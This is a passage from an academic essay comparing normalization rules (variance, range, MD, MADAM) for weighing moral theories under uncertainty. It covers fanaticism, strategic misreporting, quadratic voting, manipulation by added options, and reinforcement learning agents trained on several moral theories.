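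The trouble with the fundamental prior is that it leaves out everything the agent knows about her own life. Suppose one decision in 100 is grave according to her prior, but half of the decisions she actually faces are. Across all the decisions she faces, the normalized utilitarian values have about seven times the standard deviation of the Kantian ones. The theories have equal influence only over the decisions she would have expected before she knew anything.

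### Is the measure justified?

Gustafsson rejects the use of past priors, as he does resolute choice, largely because both give an earlier time authority over what the agent should do now. A defender could answer that a fundamental prior can represent the agent's present standards of evidence rather than a past state of mind, and that on a Bayesian view her current credences already depend on it. This is a decent answer to the objection about the past, but it doesn't explain why she should set aside her evidence when choosing a scale, given that she uses that evidence for everything else.

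Gustafsson also repeats an objection from Pivato's (2021) book review, *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord*, that MacAskill and colleagues neither motivate nor justify their measure. Gustafsson adds that it is an ad hoc device they need to make the theory work. That seems a bit harsh, because equal say does give a reason to weight options by how often they will come up. But that is a reason to use current credences, which produce a moving scale. The case for using the prior instead rests mostly on the stable scale it gives.

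MacAskill also uses a measure to repair the Borda Rule, but Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep the rule's advice from depending implausibly on irrelevant empirical features of a decision. The same doubt applies to variance normalization. Suppose there are 99 ways of phrasing a lie for every way of telling the truth, and the measure is proportional to the number of phrasings. The standard deviation is then about a tenth of the gap in value between lying and telling the truth, whereas it would be half the gap if the two had equal weight. Theories on which lying matters would therefore get about five times the multiplier, just because there are more ways to phrase a lie.

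### Theories without bounds

Pooled range normalization doesn't work for total utilitarianism, which has no best or worst option and so no finite range to equalize. MacAskill and colleagues count it as a virtue of variance normalization that it can handle many such theories, provided the weights on options shrink fast enough as their values grow.

To see how fast the weights must fall, suppose the possible values on some theory are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each doubling of value divides the weight by a fixed factor.

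| Weight falls, per doubling, by a factor of | Mean | Mean distance from the median | Mean difference between pairs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Undefined |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.71 | Infinite |
| 8 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.56 |

When the statistic is infinite, dividing by it reduces every difference on the theory to zero, so the theory has no influence. In the second row, this happens under variance normalization but not under MADAM or MD. Whether total utilitarianism has any influence could therefore depend on how much prior weight an agent gives to options far larger than any she will ever have. Few people have a view about what that weight should be, and it is hard to see what would make one view correct.

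Variance normalization's advantage over range normalization also shrinks if the agent averages over decisions. Each decision with finitely many options has a finite range, even on an unbounded theory. Suppose every decision has two options, the possible gaps are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the probabilities follow the second row. The average range is then 3, but the average variance is infinite, so only range normalization works for this unbounded theory. Averaging the standard deviations would give a finite number, but the voting-power argument adds up squared differences, so it supports averaging the variances.

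Broad rules also have difficulty with incomparable options, where a theory says that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. A theory might rank everything the agent can do today but leave gaps among other possible options. A narrow rule can use this theory today, but a broad rule also needs values for the options in the gaps. The other main reason MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow rules is that they think these rules have a principled way to stop such incomparability from spreading.

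### Duplicated options and irrelevant differences

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong tests five of the rules (all except MADAM) on changes that shouldn't matter. The first change adds a clone of an existing option, with the same value as the original on every theory. Only range normalization is sure to be unaffected, since a clone can't change the maximum or the minimum. For example, suppose options a, b and c have the values 2, 1, 0 on theory 1 and 0, 2, 1 on theory 2. Each theory uses the same three numbers, so every rule starts with an exchange rate of 1. Adding a second copy of b gives 2, 1, 1, 0 on theory 1 and 0, 2, 2, 1 on theory 2, which changes the exchange rate under every rule except range normalization.

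His other test adds an irrelevant difference between possible worlds. Suppose worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the agent will learn which one she is in before choosing between a good act and a bad one. Only her act in world 1 matters on theory 1, and only her act in world 2 matters on theory 2. Where the choice matters, the good act is better by 4. Each of her four policies therefore has an expected value of 2 or 0 on each theory, and the exchange rate is 1 again.

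Now suppose that in world 2 the light from a distant star might be slightly redder or slightly bluer, with equal probability, and that the agent will notice which. The colour doesn't affect value under any theory, but she now has eight policies, because she could act well under one colour and badly under the other. Theory 2's expected values become 0 for two policies, 1 for four and 2 for two. Half of these values equal the mean, so theory 2's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71.

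| Rule | Exchange rate after duplicating b | Exchange rate after adding the star |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mean-min | 1.25 | 1 |
| MD | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| MADAM | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Each rate is the number of theory 2 units that count as much as one theory 1 unit, and all the rates were 1 before the change. Under variance normalization, the colour of a star has increased theory 2's weight by about 41%. With 100 equally likely shades, its weight would be ten times the original. Armstrong calls this failure a big worry because it means an agent can't separate out the irrelevant features of the world and think only about the relevant ones. Range normalization passes both tests, and he notes with some surprise that the "dumbest" rule has the best formal properties.

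A measure solves the first problem if the two copies of b share b's old weight. A broad scale also handles a duplicate that appears as an extra option, because the agent fixed her multipliers before she knew which options would be available. A measure can't handle that case for a narrow rule.

The star case is harder. If policies with identical values share weight, theory 2 has three equally weighted levels, 0, 1 and 2, and a standard deviation of 0.82. To bring the standard deviation back to 1, the measure would have to give no weight to policies that respond to the star's colour, which requires knowing in advance that the colour is irrelevant.

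But Armstrong's test is about variance across complete policies. If the agent instead computes the variance within each decision and averages, the star doesn't change the average, because it splits World 2 into two decisions, each with half the original probability and the same variance as before. This counts considerably in favour of averaging over decisions, since variance, MD and MADAM then pass a test that they fail when applied to policies.

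### A standard that nobody can apply

Nobody can list all possible decisions, let alone work out how much is at stake in each according to every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that agents will often have very little idea what a broad rule recommends, but they defend it as a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure. Utilitarians respond similarly to the complaint that nobody can calculate the consequences of every act.

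The defence is weaker here than for utilitarianism. A theory of moral uncertainty is for people who can't find out which moral theory is true. If facts they can't know can determine what they should do, one could do without a theory of uncertainty and say that they should do whatever the true moral theory requires. The prior is at least a fact about the agent, but she may have no better access to it than to the moral truth.

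She might manage an approximation. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that going through all possible actions or policies is often intractable, and suggests looking for a rule that is easy to apply by sampling, probably one based on variance. The agent could recall 100 varied decisions and estimate each theory's average variance from those. But the sample could miss rare, grave decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is grave, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time. In the example of the two kinds of lie, if her sample missed the grave decisions, she would give utilitarianism more than three times the weight it should have.

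### Fanaticism or independence

Narrow variance normalization, which uses only the available options, doesn't rule out fanaticism entirely. Some people who discuss these rules claim that only narrow normalization fully avoids fanaticism, so that an agent has to choose between avoiding it and satisfying the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Narrow rules do avoid it when there are two options, since a theory with less than half the credence can never outweigh a single rival that holds the rest. But with $n$ equally weighted options, the largest possible gap on a variance-normalized theory is $\sqrt{2n}$ standard deviations. A theory with a credence of 0.001 could therefore outweigh a lead of one standard deviation on a theory with all the remaining credence only if there were about half a million options. That is out of the question for a choice between lying and telling the truth, though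 perhaps not for a choice between complete plans.

Broad variance normalization makes it easier for a theory with very low credence to override the others. Take a theory on which the only thing that matters is never launching a nuclear weapon, and suppose that decisions about a launch make up a share $g$ of all possible decisions. If each launch decision has two equally weighted options, the normalized gap between them is $2/\sqrt{g}$. When $g$ is one in a trillion, that is 2 million standard deviations. A credence of just over one in a million in this theory is then enough to override a gap of 2 standard deviations on a theory that has the rest of the agent's credence.

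The normalization limits how often this can happen, though. If every decision has two equally weighted options, an average variance of 1 means an average squared gap of 4, so gaps of $K$ or more can occur in at most $4/K^2$ of decisions. A theory with a credence of one in a million needs a gap of about 2 million to override a gap of 2, so it can do this in at most about one decision in a trillion. All of the launch theory's variance comes from decisions about launches, so it has no influence on other decisions.

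The limit applies to decisions as the measure weights them, and those weights may differ greatly from how often an agent faces each decision. If an officer's job is to decide about launches, a theory she almost entirely rejects could determine every important decision of her career. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) argues that MEC inherits fanaticism from expected value theory and that normalization does not fix this. The officer's case supports that conclusion for broad rules.

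In return, a broad rule keeps the agent's exchange rates fixed, so she avoids the reversals, cycles and dominated plans that narrow rules can produce. This tradeoff seems good for anyone who already accepts that unlikely facts with enormous stakes can sometimes determine what one should do, but it doesn't suit someone who turned to normalization mainly to escape fanaticism.

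## Misreporting, added options and other manipulation

Every normalization rule needs someone to supply a list of options and a set of values. Although a moral theory has no motive to exaggerate, a Kantian on a hospital ethics committee can overstate how bad a lie is according to Kantianism. Stakeholders can likewise exaggerate their own preferences when a group pools them. Whoever draws up the list can also shift the scale by adding options. An agent thinking through her own moral uncertainty has no reason to do either.

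The Moral Machine project collected the public's answers to trolley problems about self-driving cars. Noothigattu and colleagues then proposed pooling moral views by fitting a linear function to each person's preferences and averaging the parameters. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton ask how fair this averaging is to a minority when groups may report strategically.

### The best report when the others are unpredictable

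Suppose someone with a small share of the total weight reports a value $r(x)$ for each option, and the option's true value to her is $u(x)$. As in the voting-power argument, her chance of swapping two nearly tied front-runners is proportional to the gap she reports between them, and the swap is worth the true gap. If she has no idea which options will be close, she should treat all pairs alike. With $n$ options and a mean true value of $\bar u$, her expected gain is proportional to

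$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (r(A)-r(B))(u(A)-u(B)) = n\sum_x r(x)\,(u(x)-\bar u)$$

She therefore wants to score options above her mean as high as possible and options below it as low as possible. How far she can do this depends on the normalization, which limits the spread of her scores.

Under range normalization, she can give each option any score from 0 to 1, and a high score for one option doesn't limit the scores she can give the others. Her best report gives 1 to every option above her mean and 0 to every option below it. If everyone does this, the rule becomes approval voting, in which people approve or disapprove of each option.

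Variance normalization instead fixes the sum of the squared deviations of her scores from their mean $\bar r$. The deviations of $u$ sum to zero, so subtracting $\bar r$ from her scores leaves her gain unchanged, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_x (r(x)-\bar r)(u(x)-\bar u) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_x (r(x)-\bar r)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x (u(x)-\bar u)^2}$$

The budget fixes the first square root, and her true values fix the second. The two sides are equal only if $r(x)-\bar r$ is the same positive multiple of $u(x)-\bar u$ for every option. So her best report is her true values, up to a unit and a zero point that don't affect the result.

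For example, suppose options A, B, C and D are worth 18, 8, 2 and 0 to her. The mean is 7, so the deviations are 11, 1, −5 and −7. The table shows her expected gain from four reports, scaled so that the honest report gains 100 under each rule.

| Report (A, B, C, D) | Range | Variance | MD | MADAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (18, 8, 2, 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Approve A and B (1, 1, 0, 0) | 110 | 86 | 92 | 73 |
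| Approve only A (1, 0, 0, 0) | 101 | 91 | 112 | 135 |
| Reject only D (1, 1, 1, 0) | 64 | 58 | 71 | 86 |

Under MADAM, she does best by putting her whole budget on A, the option furthest from her mean. Under MD, she does best by dividing the options into two groups whose average values are as far apart as possible, which again means approving only A. Variance is the only one of the four rules under which she does best by reporting honestly.

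This gives a reason to prefer Euclidean distance, which the distance argument did not. Suppose the length of a report is limited, on some definition of length. Honesty is always best only if the boundary of the permitted reports is perpendicular to the line from the centre at every point, and only a sphere meets that condition. This reason for using variance normalization applies only where someone might lie. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists lying when those who report don't know what the others want.

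### Quadratic voting

The variance budget closely resembles quadratic voting, in which people buy votes and $x$ votes cost $x^2$. An additional vote costs roughly $2x$, so people buy votes until $2x$ equals what another vote is worth to them. Someone who cares twice as much about the result therefore buys twice as many votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reports a theorem by Lalley and Weyl that quadratic pricing is the only pricing rule that leads to the result with the highest total utility, provided everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the outcome. *A New Consensus Protocol* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues) extends quadratic voting to more than two options and proves that the most valued option wins.

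People pay with money in those versions, but Georgescu and colleagues define one in which everyone gets the same number of credits and can vote for or against each option, as long as the squares of their votes add up to no more than their credits. With 100 credits, the person in the example should cast about 7.9 votes for A, 0.7 for B, −3.6 for C and −5 for D (ignoring the requirement that votes be whole numbers). These votes are proportional to her variance-normalized values, shifted to have a mean of zero. If she voted in proportion to 18, 8, 2 and 0 instead, half her credits would go on raising all four options equally, which can't affect the result.

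Georgescu and colleagues argue that the results about money carry over to credits in large electorates, because each person would spend very little. This seems doubtful, because credits have no other use, so someone who barely cares about the outcome will still spend them all. A vote with fixed credits therefore favours the option with the highest sum of variance-normalized values, which may not be the one with the highest total utility. Such a vote suits someone who wants equal say, but Lalley and Weyl's theorem doesn't support it.

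Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed giving people credits to divide among several yes-or-no referendums. This resembles broad variance normalization, since people can save credits for the decisions that matter most to them. Separate credits for each referendum would resemble narrow normalization. Everyone would spend all their credits every time, so each referendum would become an ordinary majority vote.

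### Different beliefs about who can win

The honesty result assumes that all pairs of options are equally likely to be close, but voters often have a good idea of the front-runners. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a near-tie between two options is proportional to $b(A)\,b(B)$, where $b$ is her estimate of how likely each option is to be in contention. If the rule computes variance with the measure $q$, her best report satisfies

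$$r(x)-\bar r \;\propto\; \frac{b(x)}{q(x)}\,\bigl(u(x)-\bar u_b\bigr)$$

where $\bar r$ is now the mean of her report weighted by $q$, and $\bar u_b$ is her mean true value weighted by $b$. If everyone shares the same beliefs and the measure matches them, the ratio is 1 and honesty is still best. Otherwise, she gains by exaggerating her views about the options she considers more likely to be in contention than the measure implies.

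In the four-option example, suppose the measure weights the options equally, but she gives B and C weights of 0.45 each and A and D weights of 0.05 each. Each report in the table is scaled so that its squared deviations sum to 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Best report if all are equally likely to contend | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| Best report if B and C are the front-runners | 0.31 | 0.57 | −0.75 | −0.13 |

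She now scores B above A, her real favourite, and C below D, the option she likes least. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting can reward people for scoring another option above their favourite. Range normalization never rewards this, because she can give both A and B full marks. With these beliefs, her best report under range normalization is still 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D.

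Such reports can produce very bad outcomes. Suppose three people all like A best, but each is sure that only B or C can win, and two of them prefer B to C. Under a variance budget, each uses the whole budget to influence the contest between B and C. A gets no support and B wins, so their belief that A couldn't win is self-fulfilling. Under a range budget, all three can give A the maximum score without reducing the gap between their scores for B and C, and A wins.

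The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment, against variance normalization. By Demski's account, Quinn objected that people rarely share beliefs about election outcomes, and that when they don't, quadratic voting encourages strategic voting that is particularly bad compared with other normalization techniques. Demski didn't fully follow the justification but concluded that range normalization was probably better in practice, since strategic voters turn it into approval voting, which works quite well. He adds that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its outcomes are, rather than by how well it resists strategy.

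The three-voter case supports Quinn's warning, at least where people know the front-runners. But Demski observes that range budgets have their own drawback, because if people can't misreport their preferences, a range budget rewards them for actually acquiring more extreme ones.

Variance budgets are also open to vote trading. Suppose two people have 100 credits each to spend across several referendums, and each cares about a different one. Alone, each can cast √100, or 10, votes on the referendum they care about. If both agree to spend 50 credits on each of the two referendums, each referendum gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1, votes. Larger groups gain more. Ten advocates whose theories have uncorrelated values could roughly triple their combined influence by all submitting the group's average values.

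### Why no rule is immune to lying

Armstrong states that no normalization rule can be immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives if it respects the Pareto condition and doesn't let any single theory always get its way. A rule respects the Pareto condition if it never picks an option when another is better on every theory. Armstrong gives no proof, but economists have proved closely related theorems.

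Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, when there are at least three options, a voting rule that uses no randomness and never rewards lying must either always give one voter their favourite or prevent some options from ever winning (Lederer 2025, *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*). Their theorem is about rankings, but Aanund Hylland proved a similar one for numerical utilities in 1980. He showed that, even among rules that may use chance, the only one that never rewards lying and meets a weak unanimity condition is random dictatorship, which picks a person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. Bhaskar, Peters and Sen give a new proof of Hylland's theorem in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. MEC uses no lottery except perhaps to break ties, so it can be immune to lying only if it lets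 one theory dictate every choice.

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a voting rule that never rewards lying and satisfies a continuity condition can use only people's rankings. This is especially awkward for normalization, which is meant to use the sizes of differences in value.

Random dictatorship is a poor alternative for a morally uncertain agent. Someone with 1% credence in a theory would follow it one time in a hundred, and she would never choose a compromise.

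Lederer studies voting rules that need to remove the incentive to lie for only some voters. One of his rules picks an option if all but $k$ voters rank it first, and otherwise picks a random voter's first choice. Under this rule, a voter can't benefit from lying if the gap in value between their first and second choices is at least $k$ times the gap between their second and last. The voter in the four-option example has gaps of 10 and 8, so the guarantee covers them if $k$ is 1 but not if $k$ is 2.

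These theorems are consistent with the honesty result for variance because they use a stricter standard, under which honesty must be best whatever the others report. The variance result is only that honesty is best on average for an advocate who has little weight and can't predict the other reports. An advocate who knows the other reports can gain by lying. Suppose one advocate, with weight 0.45, values options A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and another, with weight 0.55, values them at 2, 3 and 0. Under variance normalization, B wins with honest reports, scoring 0.41 to A's 0.36. If the first advocate instead reports 3, 0 and 0, A wins, scoring 0.45 to B's 0.16.

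The other half of Armstrong's statement goes back to Kenneth Arrow. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, show that Arrow's impossibility theorem also holds for utilities built from choices among gambles, if we add a continuity axiom. The numbers help so little because a single gap on an interval scale has no meaningful size. If only A and C may affect how society ranks A and C, we can learn from each person's utilities only which of the two that person prefers.

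### Control over the list of options

Someone who controls the options can manipulate a narrow rule even if everyone reports honestly. In the earlier six-option decision, adding a terrible option made the agent switch from f to c, so anyone who wanted c to win had a reason to add it.

*Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (Menton 2010) gives an example with 15 voters who score candidates from 0 to 2. Normalized range voting stretches each ballot so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 2.

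| Candidate | Score from each of the first 7 voters | From each of the next 4 | From each of the last 4 | Total | Total if c withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | – |

If c withdraws, the rule stretches the last four voters' score for b from 1 to 2, and b wins. Supporters of a therefore benefit from keeping c on the ballot even though c can't win. On a fixed scale, b would have 12 points and win whether or not c ran. Menton reports that adding candidates can never make a chosen candidate win on a fixed scale, although it can make a chosen candidate lose by bringing in a stronger rival.

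Menton nevertheless calls normalized range voting "resistant" to this kind of control, meaning that adding candidates can work but finding the right ones is NP-hard. There is therefore probably no efficient way to find them in every large election. This offers little protection in a moral decision with six options, where a manipulator could try every possibility.

The rules differ in how easily one terrible option can distort them. Suppose a theory spreads 100 options evenly from 0 to 10, and someone adds another worth −90. The theory's multiplier falls to 10% of its old value under range, 30% under variance, 65% under MD and 73% under MADAM. It falls only to 84% under max-mean, which ignores the minimum except through its effect on the mean. Terrible options particularly suit a manipulator because there is no risk that anyone will choose them. Armstrong also worries that counting the worst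 outcome leaves an agent open to extortion.

Adding exact duplicates of options doesn't affect range normalization, but it can change the result of variance normalization. In the six-option decision, c and d are both worth 5 on theory 2, the theory's mean. Adding ten copies of each reduces theory 2's standard deviation from 2.94 to 1.41 and leaves theory 1's at 0.5. The credence in theory 2 needed for f to win drops from 0.541 to 0.361. Someone can therefore make f beat c by adding copies of c.

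Strategic reporting offers some protection against padding that honest reporting doesn't. Under a variance budget, a strategic reporter who knows that an added option can't win will place it near the average of her scores and use almost none of her budget on it. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting is independent of irrelevant alternatives and unaffected by near-copies that don't win, but they assume that everyone's votes on the other options stay the same. Someone who has already used all her credits can't vote on a new option without taking votes from the others.

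If a broad rule's measure is fixed in advance, nobody can change the scale by adding terrible or duplicate options. A manipulator can still remove a popular compromise or introduce a stronger rival, but those tactics work on any method that picks from a list. A fixed measure protects a narrow rule much less.

Fixing the measure in advance also gives great power to whoever chooses it. In the six-option decision, putting almost all the weight on c and d, which are equal on theory 2, makes f win at almost any credence. Putting almost all of it on d, e and f, which are equal on theory 1, makes c win. An agent who uses her own fundamental prior gives nobody else this power. A committee has to agree on a measure, and its members can often work out which one favours their side, so it is safest to choose the measure before they know which decisions they will face.

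## Reinforcement learning agents with several moral theories

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to act in whatever way earns the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state, and a reward function gives that step a number. Training looks for the policy, a rule assigning an action to every state, with the highest expected total reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a growing trend of treating moral good and evil as further goals to write into this function. A designer with credence in several theories can make the reward a credence-weighted sum:

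$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C(T_i)\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

Here $W_i(s,a,s')$ is the choiceworthiness, according to theory $T_i$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. An agent trained on this reward follows MEC.

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman published the first concrete algorithms for such agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Each agent moves around a small grid while a runaway trolley rolls towards $X$ people. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits someone else. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes.

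| Problem | Theory | Switch | Do nothing | Extra option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Utilitarian | −1 | −X | – |
| Classic | Deontological | −1 | 0 | – |
| Double | Utilitarian | −2 | −X | Push a man onto the track: −1 |
| Double | Deontological | −1 | 0 | Push a man onto the track: −4 |
| Doomsday | Utilitarian | −1 | −X | Trigger doomsday: −300 |
| Doomsday | Deontological | −1 | 0 | Trigger doomsday: −10 |

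In the classic problem, an agent with equal credence in both theories switches under plain MEC if $X$ is above 2. Ecoffet and Lehman multiply the deontological values by 10, which doesn't change the theory. The agent then switches only if $X$ is above 11, and $X$ never exceeds 10 in their experiments. Variance voting gives the same results on both scales.

### Variance voting over time

An agent on a grid chooses one small move at a time, so a theory has to judge each move by what it leads to. For each theory, the algorithm learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the total choiceworthiness to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the compromise policy afterwards. With $k$ actions in each state and $\mu_i(s)$ as the mean of their values, the theory's variance is

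$$\sigma_i^2 = E_s\!\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\bigr)^2\right]$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C(T_i)\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero when a theory is always indifferent. It also leaves a little of the scale problem in place, since a theory loses most of its influence if its units are so small that its standard deviation is far below 0.001.

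The variance within a state covers only the actions available there, as in narrow normalization. But the divisor is an average over all the states the agent visits, so this is a form of broad normalization. Its measure is unusual in weighting each state by how often the agent's policy reaches it. The scale therefore depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the credences and the scale.

This circle can prevent learning from settling. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's examples, an agent gives equal credence to two theories and comes to a fork. Going right is better by 100 on theory 1, and going left is better by 100 on theory 2. Each path leads to a second choice, on which the theories agree but which matters more on one of them. If the agent goes left, the second choice matters more on theory 2, whose average variance becomes 1,300 against 1,252 for theory 1. Normalization then shrinks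 theory 2's values slightly more, so the agent switches to going right. There the second choice matters more on theory 1, so theory 1's values shrink more and the agent switches back to going left. A policy of going each way half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline, but did not test, an algorithm that might find it.

### Nash voting

An alternative, Nash voting, trains a separate voter for each theory. Every voter gets the same budget for an episode, which is one run through the environment. At each step, it uses some of this budget to vote for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each voter learns to maximize choiceworthiness according to its own theory while competing with the others. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no voter can gain by changing only its own strategy.

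Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budgets because scaling the budgets would let a theory gain influence by splitting into variants. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget, and the budgets are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Utilitarianism can then cast 0.77 votes and deontology 0.63. If deontology splits into two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, they can cast 0.89 votes between them and outvote utilitarianism, although the total credence in deontology is still 0.4.

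Variance voting follows from a restricted version of this game in which each theory must vote in proportion to its real preferences, choosing only a unit and, in each state, a zero point. With squared costs, the mean is the zero point that minimizes the cost, and the largest votes the budget allows are the variance-normalized values. The proof assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which is a strong assumption when the votes affect which states the agent reaches. The result also depends on squaring the costs. If a vote's cost is its absolute size, the same reasoning puts the zero point at the median and yields MADAM normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman used absolute costs in their main Nash voting experiments because squared costs made training less stable, so variance voting doesn't follow from the game they mostly ran.

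### The trolley experiments

Each training episode used random credences and a value of $X$ drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. Ecoffet and Lehman then mapped each agent's decisions over 300 splits of credence and 300 values of $X$.

In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting followed the theory with more credence regardless of the number of people on the track, $X$, because each voter spent its whole budget on its preferred option. Variance voting switched more readily as $X$ grew.

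Variance voting could respond to the stakes only because its divisor averages over episodes with different values of $X$. If each episode is simplified to a single choice between switching and doing nothing, an agent with equal credence in both theories switches when $X$ is above about 6.2. The threshold would have been about 58 if $X$ had ranged up to 100 in training. If $X$ had been the same in every episode, variance voting would have been as insensitive to the stakes as Nash voting was.

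The **iterated problem** puts two classic problems in one episode without refilling the budgets between them. The voters can't observe the second $X$ during the first problem. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes in this setting, because a voter could save its budget when little was at stake in the first problem.

In the **double problem**, utilitarianism favours pushing a man onto the track and deontology favours doing nothing. Switching is a compromise, since it is only 1 worse than the best option on each theory. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never switched, because the voter with more credence could always impose its favourite. It sometimes did switch when the voters trained without knowing which theory they would face. Variance voting switched whenever the credences were fairly close, and did so over a wider range of credences as $X$ grew.

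The **guard problem** tests how to value future choices under each theory. A guard protects the man, so the agent must lie before it can push him. Under utilitarianism the lie itself doesn't matter, but under deontology it is a minor wrong and pushing is a much worse one. Lying and then not pushing is therefore pointless under both theories. Yet the agent often did this when it learned each theory's values by Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the best available action will follow. The utilitarian values were based on a push following the lie, but deontology won the next vote. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm instead uses the action the compromise policy takes next, which removed the error except in rare cases they attribute to unstable training.

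The **doomsday problem** adds an option that both theories consider terrible. No agent took it, but under variance voting it changed many decisions from switching to doing nothing. In a one-choice version with equally weighted options, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.37 to 0.78 when $X$ is 10. Nash voting was unaffected. Deleting options that every theory rejects would work here, but if a third theory with very little credence favoured doomsday, the option would not be deleted.

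On a grid, this failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives also depends on the layout. $Q_i$ measures the value of a move when the agent follows the compromise policy afterwards, and that policy never triggers doomsday. The doomsday option therefore adds to the variance only in states where a single move would trigger it. Moving the button one square away from the agent's route would restore the old scale.

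### Trimming extreme theories

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, change how values are combined but not how they are scaled. They treat theories as members of a society, with choiceworthiness as welfare and credence as each member's weight. A rule is $k$-fanatical if, for any existing theories and options, it is possible to add theories with total credence of at most $k$ that determine the ranking even if the others disagree. MEC is $k$-fanatical for every $k$, however small, because an added theory can have arbitrarily large differences in choiceworthiness between options.

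In one example, a firefighting robot has time to search only one of two rooms. On a utilitarian theory with credence 0.99, searching the left room is worth −1 and the right −2. On a deontological theory with credence 0.01, the left is worth −10,000 and the right −1,000. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the left room has an expected value of −100.99 and the right −11.98, so the robot searches the right room despite its high credence in the utilitarian theory, which favors the left.

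Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. For each option, the $k$-trimmed highest mean drops the theories that assign it the highest and lowest values, up to a credence of $k$ at each end, and averages the rest. It is fanatical only for credences above $k$. The highest median ranks options by their credence-weighted median value and is never fanatical. Both methods send the robot left, with $k$ set to 0.1 for the trimmed mean. The drawback is lost sensitivity to stakes, since the highest median depends only on one theory once that theory has more than half the credence. Szabo and colleagues lean towards moderate trimming.

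As they define it, though, trimming can select an option that every theory ranks lower. Here is a case with $k$ at 0.1:

| Option | Theory 1 (0.10) | Theory 2 (0.15) | Theory 3 (0.75) | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 1 | 17.17 |
| B | 96 | 97 | 0 | 24.15 |

Theory 1, which values A most, has little enough credence to be dropped, but Theory 2, which values B most, has too much. B therefore keeps all its high values and wins. Removing exactly 0.1 of credence from each end, splitting a theory where necessary, would fix this.

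A harder problem is that both rules compare levels of value across theories, while MEC requires comparing only differences. Suppose three equally credible theories value A at 2, 0 and 3 and B at 1, 5 and 0. A has the higher median, 2 against 1. Adding 10 to both of the first theory's values doesn't change what that theory implies, but the medians become 3 and 5, and B wins. Szabo and colleagues assume from the start that all theories share a unit and a zero point, so their rules don't solve the problem of finding a common scale.

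### Credences that vary by option

Szabo and Modgil (*Accounting for Context*, 2025) argue that an agent should trust a theory less where it can't apply the theory reliably. For example, a robot with little computing power may predict consequences badly but follow simple rules well. Szabo and Modgil therefore give each option its own set of credences, and prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can then select one option over another that every theory ranks higher.

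In their example, the robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right. Act utilitarianism starts with credence 0.6. A two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, starts with 0.4. The robot's limits make every evaluation unreliable except the two-level theory's view of the right room, which rests on a rule about saving lives. Multiplying the unreliable credences by 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives:

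| | Act utilitarian value (credence) | Two-level value (credence) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 (0.6) | 4 (0.4) | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 (0.13) | 3 (0.87) | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. For example, women could have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if more of them applied to departments that admit few applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the result isn't necessarily a fault.

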